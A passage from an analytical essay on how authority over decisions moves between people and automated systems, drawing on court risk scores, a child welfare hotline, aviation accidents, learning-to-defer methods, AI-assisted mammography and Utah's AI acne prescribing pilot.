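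UnitedHealth could test which account is right by taking closed cases, altering the predicted length of stay in half of them, and asking coordinators and physicians to decide again. But staff who know about the lawsuit might decide more carefully than usual. Old records would be better evidence if an update to the tool ever changed only its predictions for similar patients.

### The moral crumple zone

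A physician signs every denial at UnitedHealth, so a patient can blame the physician who signed theirs. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) warns that such a person may be the wrong one to blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers.

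One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall and never recovered. They made serious mistakes, but pilot error is an incomplete explanation because automation had reduced pilots' practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them at a very difficult moment.

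Measuring how much authority a reviewer really has can help distinguish a crumple zone from ordinary responsibility. A physician who has time to read the file, and whose opinion would change the result, is responsible for a bad denial. But if the physician would face discipline for departing from the prediction, they have much less control, and most of the blame belongs to whoever set the target. The physician's signature on the form would look the same in either case. A law that requires a human reviewer can therefore create a crumple zone if it doesn't also ensure that the reviewer can change outcomes.

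In Robodebt, the people nearest to the system were often the recipients. The letters made a debt look like the result of their own failure to report income or reply in time, although they had no say in how the software calculated it. The staff who answered their calls hadn't chosen the method either.

People can also blame the machine to protect its managers. Robodebt's software divided annual income by 26, as officials intended, though the name suggests a robot out of control. A lawsuit that focuses on whether an AI replaced physicians could similarly misplace the blame if the real cause was a target that managers set.

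### Outcomes that nobody chose

These cases strongly support the view that automated systems are instruments of the people who deploy them. The officials who approved the Robodebt calculation could understand all of it, and the government could end it by changing its mind. If UnitedHealth's managers did impose the 1 percent goal, they turned a planning aid into a limit on care, and they could have dropped the goal without changing the software.

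This view is less convincing for systems that learn their rules from data. Suppose the bank trains its credit program twice, with the same records and goal but different starting random numbers. Each version judges 900 of 1,000 applicants correctly, but the two disagree about 60 people. Whether those 60 get a loan depends on which version the bank happens to install, and no designer or manager has made a judgment about them that anyone could reverse.

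People did not necessarily choose the other 940 outcomes, either. Both versions might refuse applicants who have recently moved house, because of a pattern in the old records that nobody at the bank has noticed. Something similar may explain why the coding agent in the farming trial had strong leanings even without instructions to take a side. Probably nobody at Anthropic had decided how economists should measure farm productivity.

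Feedback can also move a system away from what its managers wanted. Suppose a tool predicts a 20-day patient stay, and staff, who are allowed to miss the prediction by 1 percent, always end stays 1 percent early. If the company retrains the tool each year on the latest stays, the prediction falls by 1 percent a year, to about 18 days after ten years. Staff meet the target every year, but the predicted stay becomes about two days shorter without anyone having decided that patients need less time.

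Defenders of the instrument view can reply that managers chose to retrain the tool on those stays and failed to check the results. That is a good reason to hold the company responsible, just as the law can hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite the owner didn't want. But a company can be responsible for outcomes its managers don't control. Managers who are unaware of the drift still decide whether the company uses the tool, while the length of an individual stay depends on a pattern that none of them chose.

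The bank could train several versions of its program and send the loan officer any applicants who get different decisions from different versions. In the example, that is 60 files a month, and she has time to study 250. If the managers learn about these applicants and still leave them to whichever version is installed, they have chosen to let chance decide.

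## When does authority return to people?

A 2011 law in Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. The score estimated how likely the person was to miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges kept formal authority over every case, but the score soon affected who went home. In a 2018 study, the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. The Intercept (2020) reported that the rise was larger among people rated low or moderate risk.

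By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the rise had disappeared. Judges still had the tool but followed it less often. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. If the law caused the whole rise, the new system changed the outcome for about 13 defendants in 100 at first, and for six or fewer less than five years later.

### Cover for a lenient decision

The initial rise had less to do with new information than it might seem. Albright (2024) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that Kentucky judges already received the risk ratings before the law. From June 2011, low and moderate ratings also came with a recommendation not to demand money for the defendant's release. High ratings came with no recommendation.

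Albright compared how decisions changed in the two groups. The recommendation made judges about 50 percent more likely to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, an increase of 10 to 15 percentage points. The prediction hadn't changed, so it can't explain the increase.

Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges: if someone they released committed a violent crime, some of the blame would go to the legislature that recommended release. The results fit this explanation, but judges may also have just done what the legislature asked, or found it easier to accept a suggestion than to think of an alternative.

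Cover may also help explain why the effect faded, though Albright's data end in 2013 and can't be used to test this. Suppose a judge follows the recommendation to release 100 people she would otherwise have kept in jail. Ninety come back to court and stay out of trouble, and ten do not. She hears about the ten, perhaps through the newspapers, while the ninety attract little notice. If she had jailed all 100, she would never have learned that ninety of them were safe to release. A judge who follows the tool therefore keeps seeing reasons to stop, while one who ignores it never sees the successes that might change her mind. Similarly, the plant operator who switched off a good controller learned nothing more about it.

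The visible mistakes at the bank were the loan officer's overrides, while those in Kentucky were releases that the tool had recommended. In both cases, authority can move away from the side that favours the riskier option, even if that side is right more often.

### Sentencing scores in Virginia

Virginia's judges seem to have lost interest in a similar tool even sooner. The state wanted to free prison beds for violent offenders by keeping a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. In July 2002 it introduced a statewide score for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud. If someone scored below a cut-off, the front page of the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative such as probation or, in more serious cases, a shorter jail term.

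Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed the algorithm's recommendation to keep a defendant out of jail or prison in 44 percent of cases. But they would have kept some of these defendants out anyway, since they did so for 16 percent of defendants who had no such recommendation.

Comparing defendants who score one point above and one point below the cut-off gives a better measure of the tool's influence, because they are much alike but only the lower scorers get the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be jailed or imprisoned, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Reversing the recommendation would therefore have changed whether about six in 100 defendants near the cut-off were locked up.

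This effect was largest in the first two years. In most later periods, the estimates are compatible with no effect. The share of low scorers whom judges spared also fell, from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the tool may have lost its novelty after the initial training, or that judges tried it and did not find it useful.

A judge could hardly have learned from experience whether it was useful. Among people who avoided jail, the reconviction rate was about 14 percentage points higher in the riskiest tenth than in the least risky tenth. If a judge sentenced 20 people from each group, she could expect about three more reconvictions among the riskier 20, spread over three years. She probably wouldn't notice the difference unless someone kept count for her.

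Ignoring the tool was also easy. Virginia's sentencing guidelines already recommended a range for each case, and the score only added a more lenient option. A judge who rejected that option and sentenced within the original range still complied with the guidelines, so she didn't have to explain her decision. One judge likened using the score to going to psychics, and only about half of the judges in a statewide survey said they always or almost always considered it.

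### What judges did with their discretion

When judges in Virginia departed from the score, they were particularly lenient with young people, whom the tool treated as high risk. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison added only 9. Yet judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to show leniency to someone under 23 than to an older person with the same score and the same guideline sentence.

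The judges were probably more lenient with young defendants because courts have long treated young people as less to blame for what they do, not because they misjudged who would reoffend. The tool's score measured only risk. In the journal version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. Readers may therefore disagree about whether the judges should have followed it, depending on whether they care more about reducing the prison population or giving young people a second chance.

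Among defendants without a recommendation for leniency, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to show leniency to black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. In Kentucky, too, Albright found that black defendants benefited less from a lenient recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more black defendants responded less to these recommendations.

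There is also no evidence that judges were correcting bad predictions when they departed from the official risk score. Stevenson and Doleac built a second score and found that it did not predict these departures. But their score used much the same records as the official one, so it could not capture anything a judge had learned in the courtroom.

Virginia had also introduced a separate score for sex offenders in 2001. It could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, but sentences for rape became about 24 percent shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score, which is the same kind of cover that Albright describes. If so, judges shortened many sentences with a tool meant to lengthen them. The state had little control over how judges used the score it had introduced.

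### Wrong scores on a child welfare hotline

It would be more useful if people took back authority only when the machine was wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a child welfare hotline where something close to this happened.

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condensed hundreds of data points about a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

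A fault in the tool sometimes made it read a zero in a family's records where there should have been another number, as if a parent with a criminal record had none. Some details of a case also changed later. The researchers recalculated the scores, so for each call they knew both the score the worker saw and the score the worker should have seen.

Researchers could compare calls for which workers had seen similar scores but the correct scores differed. Workers sent these calls for investigation at different rates, which they would not have done if they had followed the displayed scores blindly.

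| Calls | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 on the screen, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 on the screen, all others | About 30% |
| Marked as mandatory, all | 66% |
| Marked as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

The investigations suggest that the workers were right to worry. When they referred calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15 for investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the tool had underestimated, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

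Workers were less successful when the score was too high. Outside the highest group, they investigated overestimated calls about as often as correctly scored ones. This may be because a worker can find a conviction that the score doesn't reflect, but nothing in the file stands out when the score is too high. Workers may also have preferred investigating a safe family to missing a child in danger.

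The fault was not random, because records could go missing only for families that had them. The underestimated families therefore had more worrying histories than others shown with the same score. This doesn't undermine the result, because the county would want its workers to respond to those histories. But the workers could have done so without realising that any score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if the screen had shown the data behind each score. Instead, workers corrected many individual decisions while the software kept producing bad scores, and only the people who maintained it could fix the cause.

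The workers did give the tool's score some weight. After the tool was introduced, they investigated 71 percent of the calls that belonged in the mandatory group, up from 58 percent. They went against the score more often when their other information disagreed with it. They could do this because they heard the call themselves, could look up the family's records, and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed.

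### Algorithm aversion

People sometimes override less selectively. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when the evidence shows it is more accurate than a person, which they called algorithm aversion. One of their tasks was to use admissions data to predict how well students would do on a business degree.

Suppose a program makes 80 correct predictions out of 100 and a person makes 70. Someone who gives up on the program after one bad prediction will make 30 mistakes in 100 instead of 20. Someone who keeps using it but overrides ten of its predictions, seven of them correctly, will make 16. Both people take back some authority after seeing the program make mistakes, but only the second has a way of telling which predictions are wrong.

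The opposite tendency, automation bias, would have left all 20 mistakes in place. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, such as identifying an engine fault, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of human behaviour. Even the best of these forecasts are often wrong, so people who use them soon see them fail. This may partly explain why judges came to rely less on their risk scores, while pilots in a simulator shut down engines that were working.

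In later experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Designers may therefore give users a little control over a system so that they accept it, but this can transfer more authority to the system than it leaves with users.

Suppose a university has a program that predicts each applicant's score out of 100, and the rule is to admit anyone with a prediction of at least 60. The staff distrust the program and make all the decisions themselves. The university then lets them adjust each prediction by up to five points, and they agree to use it. If the predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 100, an adjustment can change the decision only for applicants with predictions between about 55 and 65. The staff now have real authority over at most 10 percent of applicants, compared with all of them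 before they accepted the program.

### The collision over Überlingen

The judges and hotline workers could take back authority one case at a time. In aviation, regulators have decided for everyone whether people or automated systems have authority, and they have decided in opposite ways after different accidents.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were on course to collide near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Each plane had a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). The two systems exchange signals, and when the planes are about 35 seconds apart, one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other gets an instruction to descend.

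An air traffic controller in Zurich was supposed to keep a Tupolev and a Boeing apart long before their onboard collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) had to act. He was working alone at two screens, and maintenance had disabled his telephones and one of his collision warnings. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS instructed them to climb, and the Boeing's TCAS instructed its crew to descend. According to FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the Tupolev's copilot objected that the device said "climb", and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both planes descended, and all 71 people aboard died in the collision.

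The Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions first, while the Boeing's operator told its pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system (TCAS). *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU), found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. Three months after the collision, the BFU had already recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever a controller tells them, unless doing so is too dangerous. The international rules now require this, so the accident shifted authority from controllers to TCAS.

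Letting each crew decide, as the county let its hotline workers do, would not have worked because the TCAS manoeuvre protects both planes only if both crews follow it. The Boeing's pilots followed their device's instructions and died because the Tupolev's crew did not follow theirs. The Tupolev's crew also had little reliable information on which to base a decision. They had seen the other plane on their display, but the display is not precise enough for planning a manoeuvre. The controller then told them that the traffic was ahead to their right, at two o'clock, when it was coming from the left.

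The new rule gives the device priority only once it has told a crew to climb or descend, and controllers keep planes apart the rest of the time. Regulators could defend this rule after very few accidents because they could work out from the design what happens when one crew follows the device and the other does the opposite. They didn't need to count how often pilots or controllers had been right.

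The lesson of the Überlingen collision, that pilots should follow TCAS over a controller, could have been learned from an earlier near miss. In January 2001, a controller in Japan confused two airliners and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending when TCAS instructed them to climb, while the other plane was descending on instructions from its own TCAS. The planes narrowly missed each other, and the 747's final dive seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators also urged that pilots always follow TCAS, but their recommendations came out seventeen months after the near miss and a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

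### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX led regulators to limit the plane's automation. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The MAX had an automatic trim system, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On both flights the sensor was wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

The pilots had the formal authority to overrule the automated system, but in practice it had more control over the plane's path than they did. They could trim the nose back up or use switches to cut the system's power. But the system could start again after they had trimmed the nose up, and they had to work out what was happening among several other alarms.

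Regulators around the world grounded the plane. When the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, it required software changes and new simulator training for pilots. The system now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once for each event, and its push is limited so that pilots can counter it by pulling back on the control column.

Unlike the vending machine company, which limited how often people could correct the machine, the FAA limited how far the automation could push the nose down, so that a pilot could always stop it, even without understanding why the nose was dropping. That limit is a stronger protection than a right to override.

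In both aviation decisions, regulators gave priority to the person or system likely to have better information in the few seconds available. At Überlingen, each plane's device had measured the other plane's position and coordinated a plan with the other device, while the controller was looking at another screen. The 737 MAX's system was acting on one bad reading, which the pilots could check against their other instruments.

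### Getting authority back and using it well

People can regain authority without making better decisions. Judges needed only to see the score's mistakes and be free to ignore its recommendations, which would have been possible even if the score had been much better than they were. To improve decisions, people also need information that the machine lacks or has got wrong, and enough skill to use it.

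| | Mistakes people could see | Information of their own | Practice without the system | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky and Virginia judges | Mainly releases that went wrong | What they learned in court | Years of it | Judges drifted back to earlier habits |
| Hotline workers | Records that didn't fit the score | The call and the family's records | Training before the tool arrived | Workers overrode wrong scores more often |
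| Tupolev crew | None in time | An imprecise display and the view at night | Little use in 35 seconds | Regulators gave the device priority |
| 737 MAX crews | A dive they had not ordered | Their other instruments | Flying by hand, but little preparation for this fault | Regulators limited the system |

People can't regain authority over a decision on their own once a rule has removed them from it. Only the bank's managers can return the low-scoring applicants to the loan officer. Robodebt's staff were in a similar position, and the averaging ended only after the government conceded in court.

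Aviation is unusual in having bodies that can investigate an accident and change the rules for every airline. Its accidents are also hard to overlook, whereas a bank's wrongful refusals may never come to light. Authority is therefore more likely to return to people after a few spectacular failures than after many ordinary ones, even when the ordinary ones do more harm in total.

People can also lose the ability to take authority back. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether hotline workers who start after the tool is introduced will catch its mistakes as well as those who had worked without it. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and new workers replace them, about a third of the original group will remain after five years. The county could test the newcomers by having them judge some calls before they see the score.

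## Can shifts of authority be planned in advance?

Regulators gave collision-avoidance devices priority over air traffic controllers only after 71 people had died in a midair collision. Engineers, computer scientists and health officials have tried to write such rules in advance, specifying when a decision passes from a person to a machine and when it returns to the person.

### Switching control by brain activity

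In adaptive automation, a system moves tasks between a person and a machine while they work, as conditions change. One early idea was to return a task to people when their attention dropped.

Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, describe a NASA system that did this with electrodes on the scalp. The electrodes picked up brain activity in three frequency bands, called theta, alpha and beta from slowest to fastest. Beta activity tends to be stronger when people are alert, and theta activity when they are inattentive. The system combined them into an index of engagement:

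engagement = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

Suppose an operator's beta, alpha and theta readings are 6, 7 and 5. Dividing beta by the sum of alpha and theta gives an index of 0.50. A little later the readings are 5, 8 and 6, and the index falls to 0.36. Under a correcting rule, this drop switches the task to manual. Doing the work should make her more alert, so the index rises and the task returns to the automation. A reinforcing rule instead automates the task when the index falls, which leaves her with even less to attend to.

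The reinforcing rule was useful for testing the index but would be unsuitable for a cockpit. If a formula tracks engagement, control should switch often under the correcting rule and stay on one side for long, irregular stretches under the reinforcing one. If the formula mostly picks up noise, the two rules should produce similar patterns. Of the formulas Pope and colleagues tried, the one above fitted the expected pattern best, though only six people took part.

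Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the experiment with 36 students, who tracked a target with a joystick whenever the task was manual. The same formula again produced more switches under the correcting rule, but two other formulas did not. Tracking was also slightly better under the correcting rule, with an average error of 11.07 compared with 12.03 under the reinforcing rule. However, Freeman had tracking errors for only 18 students, and no comparison group had a task that switched equally often but at random. The students may therefore have tracked better because they worked in shorter spells, whether or not those spells matched their attention.

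The correcting rule keeps people involved, but it hands them control just when their attention is falling. That may do no harm to a student tracking a target, but a pilot could be given control of the plane at a bad moment. The rule also doesn't consider whether the person or the automated system is performing better. Someone who tracked the target perfectly would lose the task as soon as she became more alert.

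### Giving each case to whoever is likelier to be right

Computer scientists have worked on a rule that depends on the case instead of the person's state of mind. Programs have long been designed to decline to answer when their confidence is low, but passing on a case doesn't help if the person who receives it would do even worse. In 2018 Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer", in which the program also takes into account how well that person would do.

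*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a method for training a program to decide some cases and pass others to an expert. One part learns to decide cases, and another learns when to pass them on, using records of the expert's past decisions. Training a program by counting mistakes directly is hard because a small adjustment usually leaves the count unchanged. The method therefore replaces the count with a smoother measure that should lead to the same rule if there is enough data.

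The rule itself is simple. Let *m* be the probability that the program is right about a case and *e* the probability that the expert is. If all mistakes are equally bad and the expert's time is free, the program should pass on every case where *e* is greater than *m*. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a more general cost, in which *α* is the weight of an expert's mistake and *β* the cost of consulting the expert at all. If a mistake by the program costs 1, it should defer when

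1 − *m* > *α*(1 − *e*) + *β*.

Suppose the bank sorts 1,000 loan files into three kinds and knows how often the program and the loan officer would be right about each kind. In the last column, *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.1, so the officer's time on a file counts a tenth as much as a wrong decision.

| Applicants | Files | Program right | Officer right | Who decides if her time is free | Who decides if her time costs 0.1 |
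|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 700 | 92% | 85% | Program | Program |
| Self-employed | 200 | 75% | 80% | Officer | Program |
| No credit history | 100 | 60% | 78% | Officer | Officer |

The program alone would get 854 files right, and the officer alone 833. If each file goes to whichever is more likely to be right, they get 882 right together. If the rule also adds a penalty *β* of 0.10 per file for the officer's time, self-employed applicants' files go to the program, because its error rate of 0.25 is lower than her error rate of 0.20 plus the penalty. The total falls to 872, but the bank saves her time on 200 files. Those 200 decisions moved to the program because someone changed *β*, with no change in either party's accuracy.

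In practice, the bank has to estimate *m* and *e* from incomplete records, because it sees the officer's judgment only on the files she gets. The 2024 paper also treats the expert as a fixed predictor, but an officer who gets fewer files may become less accurate and then get even fewer.

Researchers are working on some of these problems. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with systems that keep learning while the experts vary. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent methods for handling missing records of experts' decisions, controlling how much work each party gets, and deferring when conditions shift over time. A limit on workload would stop the program from sending the officer 300 files when she has time for 100, but with any of these methods the bank would still have to decide what her time is worth.

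### Which mammograms need a second reader?

Doctors have begun to consider similar rules. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and Porter (2025) propose using preset criteria to decide which patients an AI should handle alone and which it should only help clinicians with. The Swedish MASAI trial has tested a more cautious arrangement on more than 100,000 women.

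Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, according to Lund University, an AI system gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. It never cleared a woman without a radiologist reading her scan.

ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that radiologists did 44 percent less reading and that screening found 29 percent more cancers. If each scan normally had two readings, a 44 percent cut leaves an average of 1.12 readings per scan, enough for one reader for every scan and a second for about 12 in 100.

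The main test of the arrangement's safety was the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. Higher detection alone does not prove that the arrangement is safe, because single readers might still miss dangerous cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results for women randomly assigned to one arrangement or the other in 2021 and 2022.

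| | Screening with AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The news site ecancer calls the difference in the first row a 12 percent reduction. That overstates the result, since the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The researchers set out to show that the AI arrangement was no more than 20 percent worse, and the result narrowly met that standard.

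The rise in the share of cancers found is statistically clearer, but it also needs careful interpretation. Judging by the percentages, screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra 80 or so cancers found at screening, some of which might have grown too slowly to harm anyone. Reassuringly, the improvement appeared for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they started, which are less likely to be dangerous.

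This is good evidence for using a risk score to decide which scans get a second opinion. It comes from a randomised comparison, and the researchers fixed the main outcome and the acceptable margin beforehand. The researchers cannot say how much of the benefit came from sorting the scans and how much from the marks on them, because the AI group had both.

The interval cancer results also came out in January 2026, more than three years after the last women joined in December 2022. A hospital that installs a newer version of the software in the meantime has to assume that the results for the older version still apply.

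### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A plan can also tie authority to a system's track record. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering adults in Utah a first prescription for mild or moderate acne without a doctor's visit. Patients answer questions and photograph their faces, and an AI program chooses from a short list of topical treatments. It may not prescribe pills, and it must stop or call in a doctor if, for example, the patient is pregnant or the acne is severe.

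The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes state rules for 12 months for this use only, without endorsing the product. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three stages of supervision, and 97.1 ZHT's *'AI-Powered Prescriptions' Pilot Program Announced By Medical Company* (2026) gives further details.

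| Stage | Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors separately approve each prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews at least 10 percent each month, plus every reported side effect or disagreement |

Accounts of Utah's AI prescribing pilot differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a first stage in which one doctor approves each prescription, followed by daily reviews and then a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, which quotes the company's chief medical adviser, suggests that the second stage covers about 500 patients in addition to the first 100.

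The program can advance only if doctors agree with at least 95 percent of its prescriptions and it has not missed any of the conditions that should make it stop. According to 97.1 ZHT, there must also be no serious side effects, the state must approve each step in writing, and the first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. The third stage therefore cannot begin before 28 December.

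Most of the authority moves at the end of the first stage. Until then, a doctor can stop any prescription. From the second stage on, a doctor may learn of a prescription up to a week later, after the patient has started treatment. The third stage removes most of the remaining review, but every prescription still goes out under a licensed doctor's name. That doctor could end up answering for thousands of decisions when no doctor has read more than a tenth of them, a position much like what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

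### What 100 clean cases can prove

Suppose the doctors find no errors at all in the first 100 cases. If the program's true error rate is *p*, the probability of a clean run of *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean run 5 percent of the time is the 95 percent upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

This is about 3 percent for 100 cases and about 0.6 percent for 500. The last column of the table shows how easily a rarer error could go undetected.

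| Cases without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of no error so far if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A 3 percent rate of wrong prescriptions may be tolerable if the worst result is usually irritated skin, but it would be alarming for a drug that can kill. Starting with acne creams is therefore sensible, but a clean record with them would provide little evidence about whether the program should prescribe anything else.

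The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and that later patients resemble earlier ones. A program tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of patient, so if the first 100 patients include nobody with a particular rash that looks like acne, the doctors will learn nothing about how the program handles it. Several prescriptions for one patient provide less evidence than the same number for different patients. A software update can make the old record irrelevant.

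If doctors disagreed with 5 prescriptions in 100, the program would meet Utah's 95 percent agreement requirement, but the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10 percent. If the long-run rate were 7 percent, the program would have about a 29 percent chance of passing on its first 100 cases. The state says it wants agreement over hundreds of cases, which would make passing by luck less likely.

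Doctors may agree with the program because they follow its lead, as the analysts in the farming trial followed their agent's, so agreement doesn't show that the program is right. Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in earlier cases, but that figure would be much more informative if the clinicians chose a treatment before they saw the program's choice. Even two doctors who review a prescription separately can both rely on what is already on the screen. Utah could test for this by planting errors during the first stage, provided someone stops those prescriptions from going out.

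An earlier pilot in Utah shows that whether a program meets a preset standard can depend on how officials measure agreement between doctors and the AI. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. According to ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, doctors agreed with 91 percent of its renewals, or 97 percent after a second doctor had reviewed the cases. Only the second figure would meet the acne pilot's 95 percent standard.

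The State of Utah told its medical board that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is fairer than a fixed percentage, since no program can agree with both doctors when they disagree. But equal rates of agreement could hide different kinds of mistakes. Suppose two doctors disagree on 5 cases in 100, always over the strength of a cream. A program that disagrees with them equally often, but overlooks a pregnancy in one of those five cases, is clearly worse.

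In the third stage, patients will report some harms, such as a painful reaction, and a doctor then has to review the case. The monthly sample matters most for errors that patients cannot recognise. Suppose the program writes 2,000 prescriptions a month and makes one such error each month. If doctors read 10 percent of the prescriptions, they have a one in ten chance of finding that month's error, so on average they would find their first one after ten months, in a pilot that is supposed to last a year.

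### Five levels of clinical autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026) offers a more general scheme for such decisions, with five levels, each illustrated here with a hypothetical acne program.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Explains how acne creams work |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggests a cream to the doctor |
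| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares a prescription that goes out once a doctor has approved it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends prescriptions itself, within fixed limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages treatment over several months and adjusts its own approach |

The important boundaries are between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A2, the system prepares actions that are ready to carry out, so a person must give informed approval in each case. At A3 and above, it acts without that approval. Utah's pilot crosses the second boundary after the first 100 patients. The change from reviewing every prescription to reviewing a tenth of them leaves the program at A3, but it makes a real difference to how soon anyone would notice a mistake.

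Liu and Liu assign a level to each action within its workflow instead of giving the whole product a single level. By their definitions, the AI in the Swedish trial would probably be at A1 when it marked a suspicious area and at A3 when it sent a scan to one reader. A hospital that called the whole product "decision support" would overlook that the AI chose which scans went to one reader, the only decision it made without human approval.

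The ten-level ladder from 1978 described how much a computer does. Liu and Liu add two documents that specify when it may act. An automation scope of practice records what the system may do and under what conditions, similar to the limits on a nurse or trainee. An autonomy safety case records the evidence for allowing this in a particular hospital, along with the remaining risks.

If the supporting conditions fail, the hospital can withhold an action, move the system to a lower level or suspend it. For the acne program, the conditions might be that a doctor is available for urgent questions, that the software is the version the doctors tested, and that patients resemble those in the pilot. If the company updated the software, the earlier evidence would no longer apply, so the program could drop to A2 until doctors had checked another 100 prescriptions, even if no one had been harmed.

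The scheme is a proposal, and Liu and Liu say their examples do not show that any system is safe. They also want independent researchers to check whether different people would assign the same level to the same system. Problems are likely at A2, because a doctor who approves prescriptions without reading them in effect moves the program to A3. To make human review effective, Liu and Liu propose controls that a hospital would need before it could rely on the A2 label. Liu and Liu add that a system does not have to become more autonomous and may belong at A1 or A2 permanently.

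### Who sets the thresholds?

All of these plans still depend on human judgment about who should decide. Someone sets the price of the loan officer's time, the risk score at which a scan gets a second reader, or the rate of agreement at which doctors stop approving prescriptions. In Utah, a company may propose its own benchmarks, but the AI office and the agency that regulates the profession have to approve them, with advice from clinicians. The approved benchmarks are public.

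Publication is an advantage over the arrangements at most firms, where outsiders could not tell how much evidence was enough. But the AI office must both protect the public and foster innovation, and the company presumably saves money at each stage because its doctors read fewer prescriptions. Patients, who bear the risk of a wrong prescription, do not sign the agreement.

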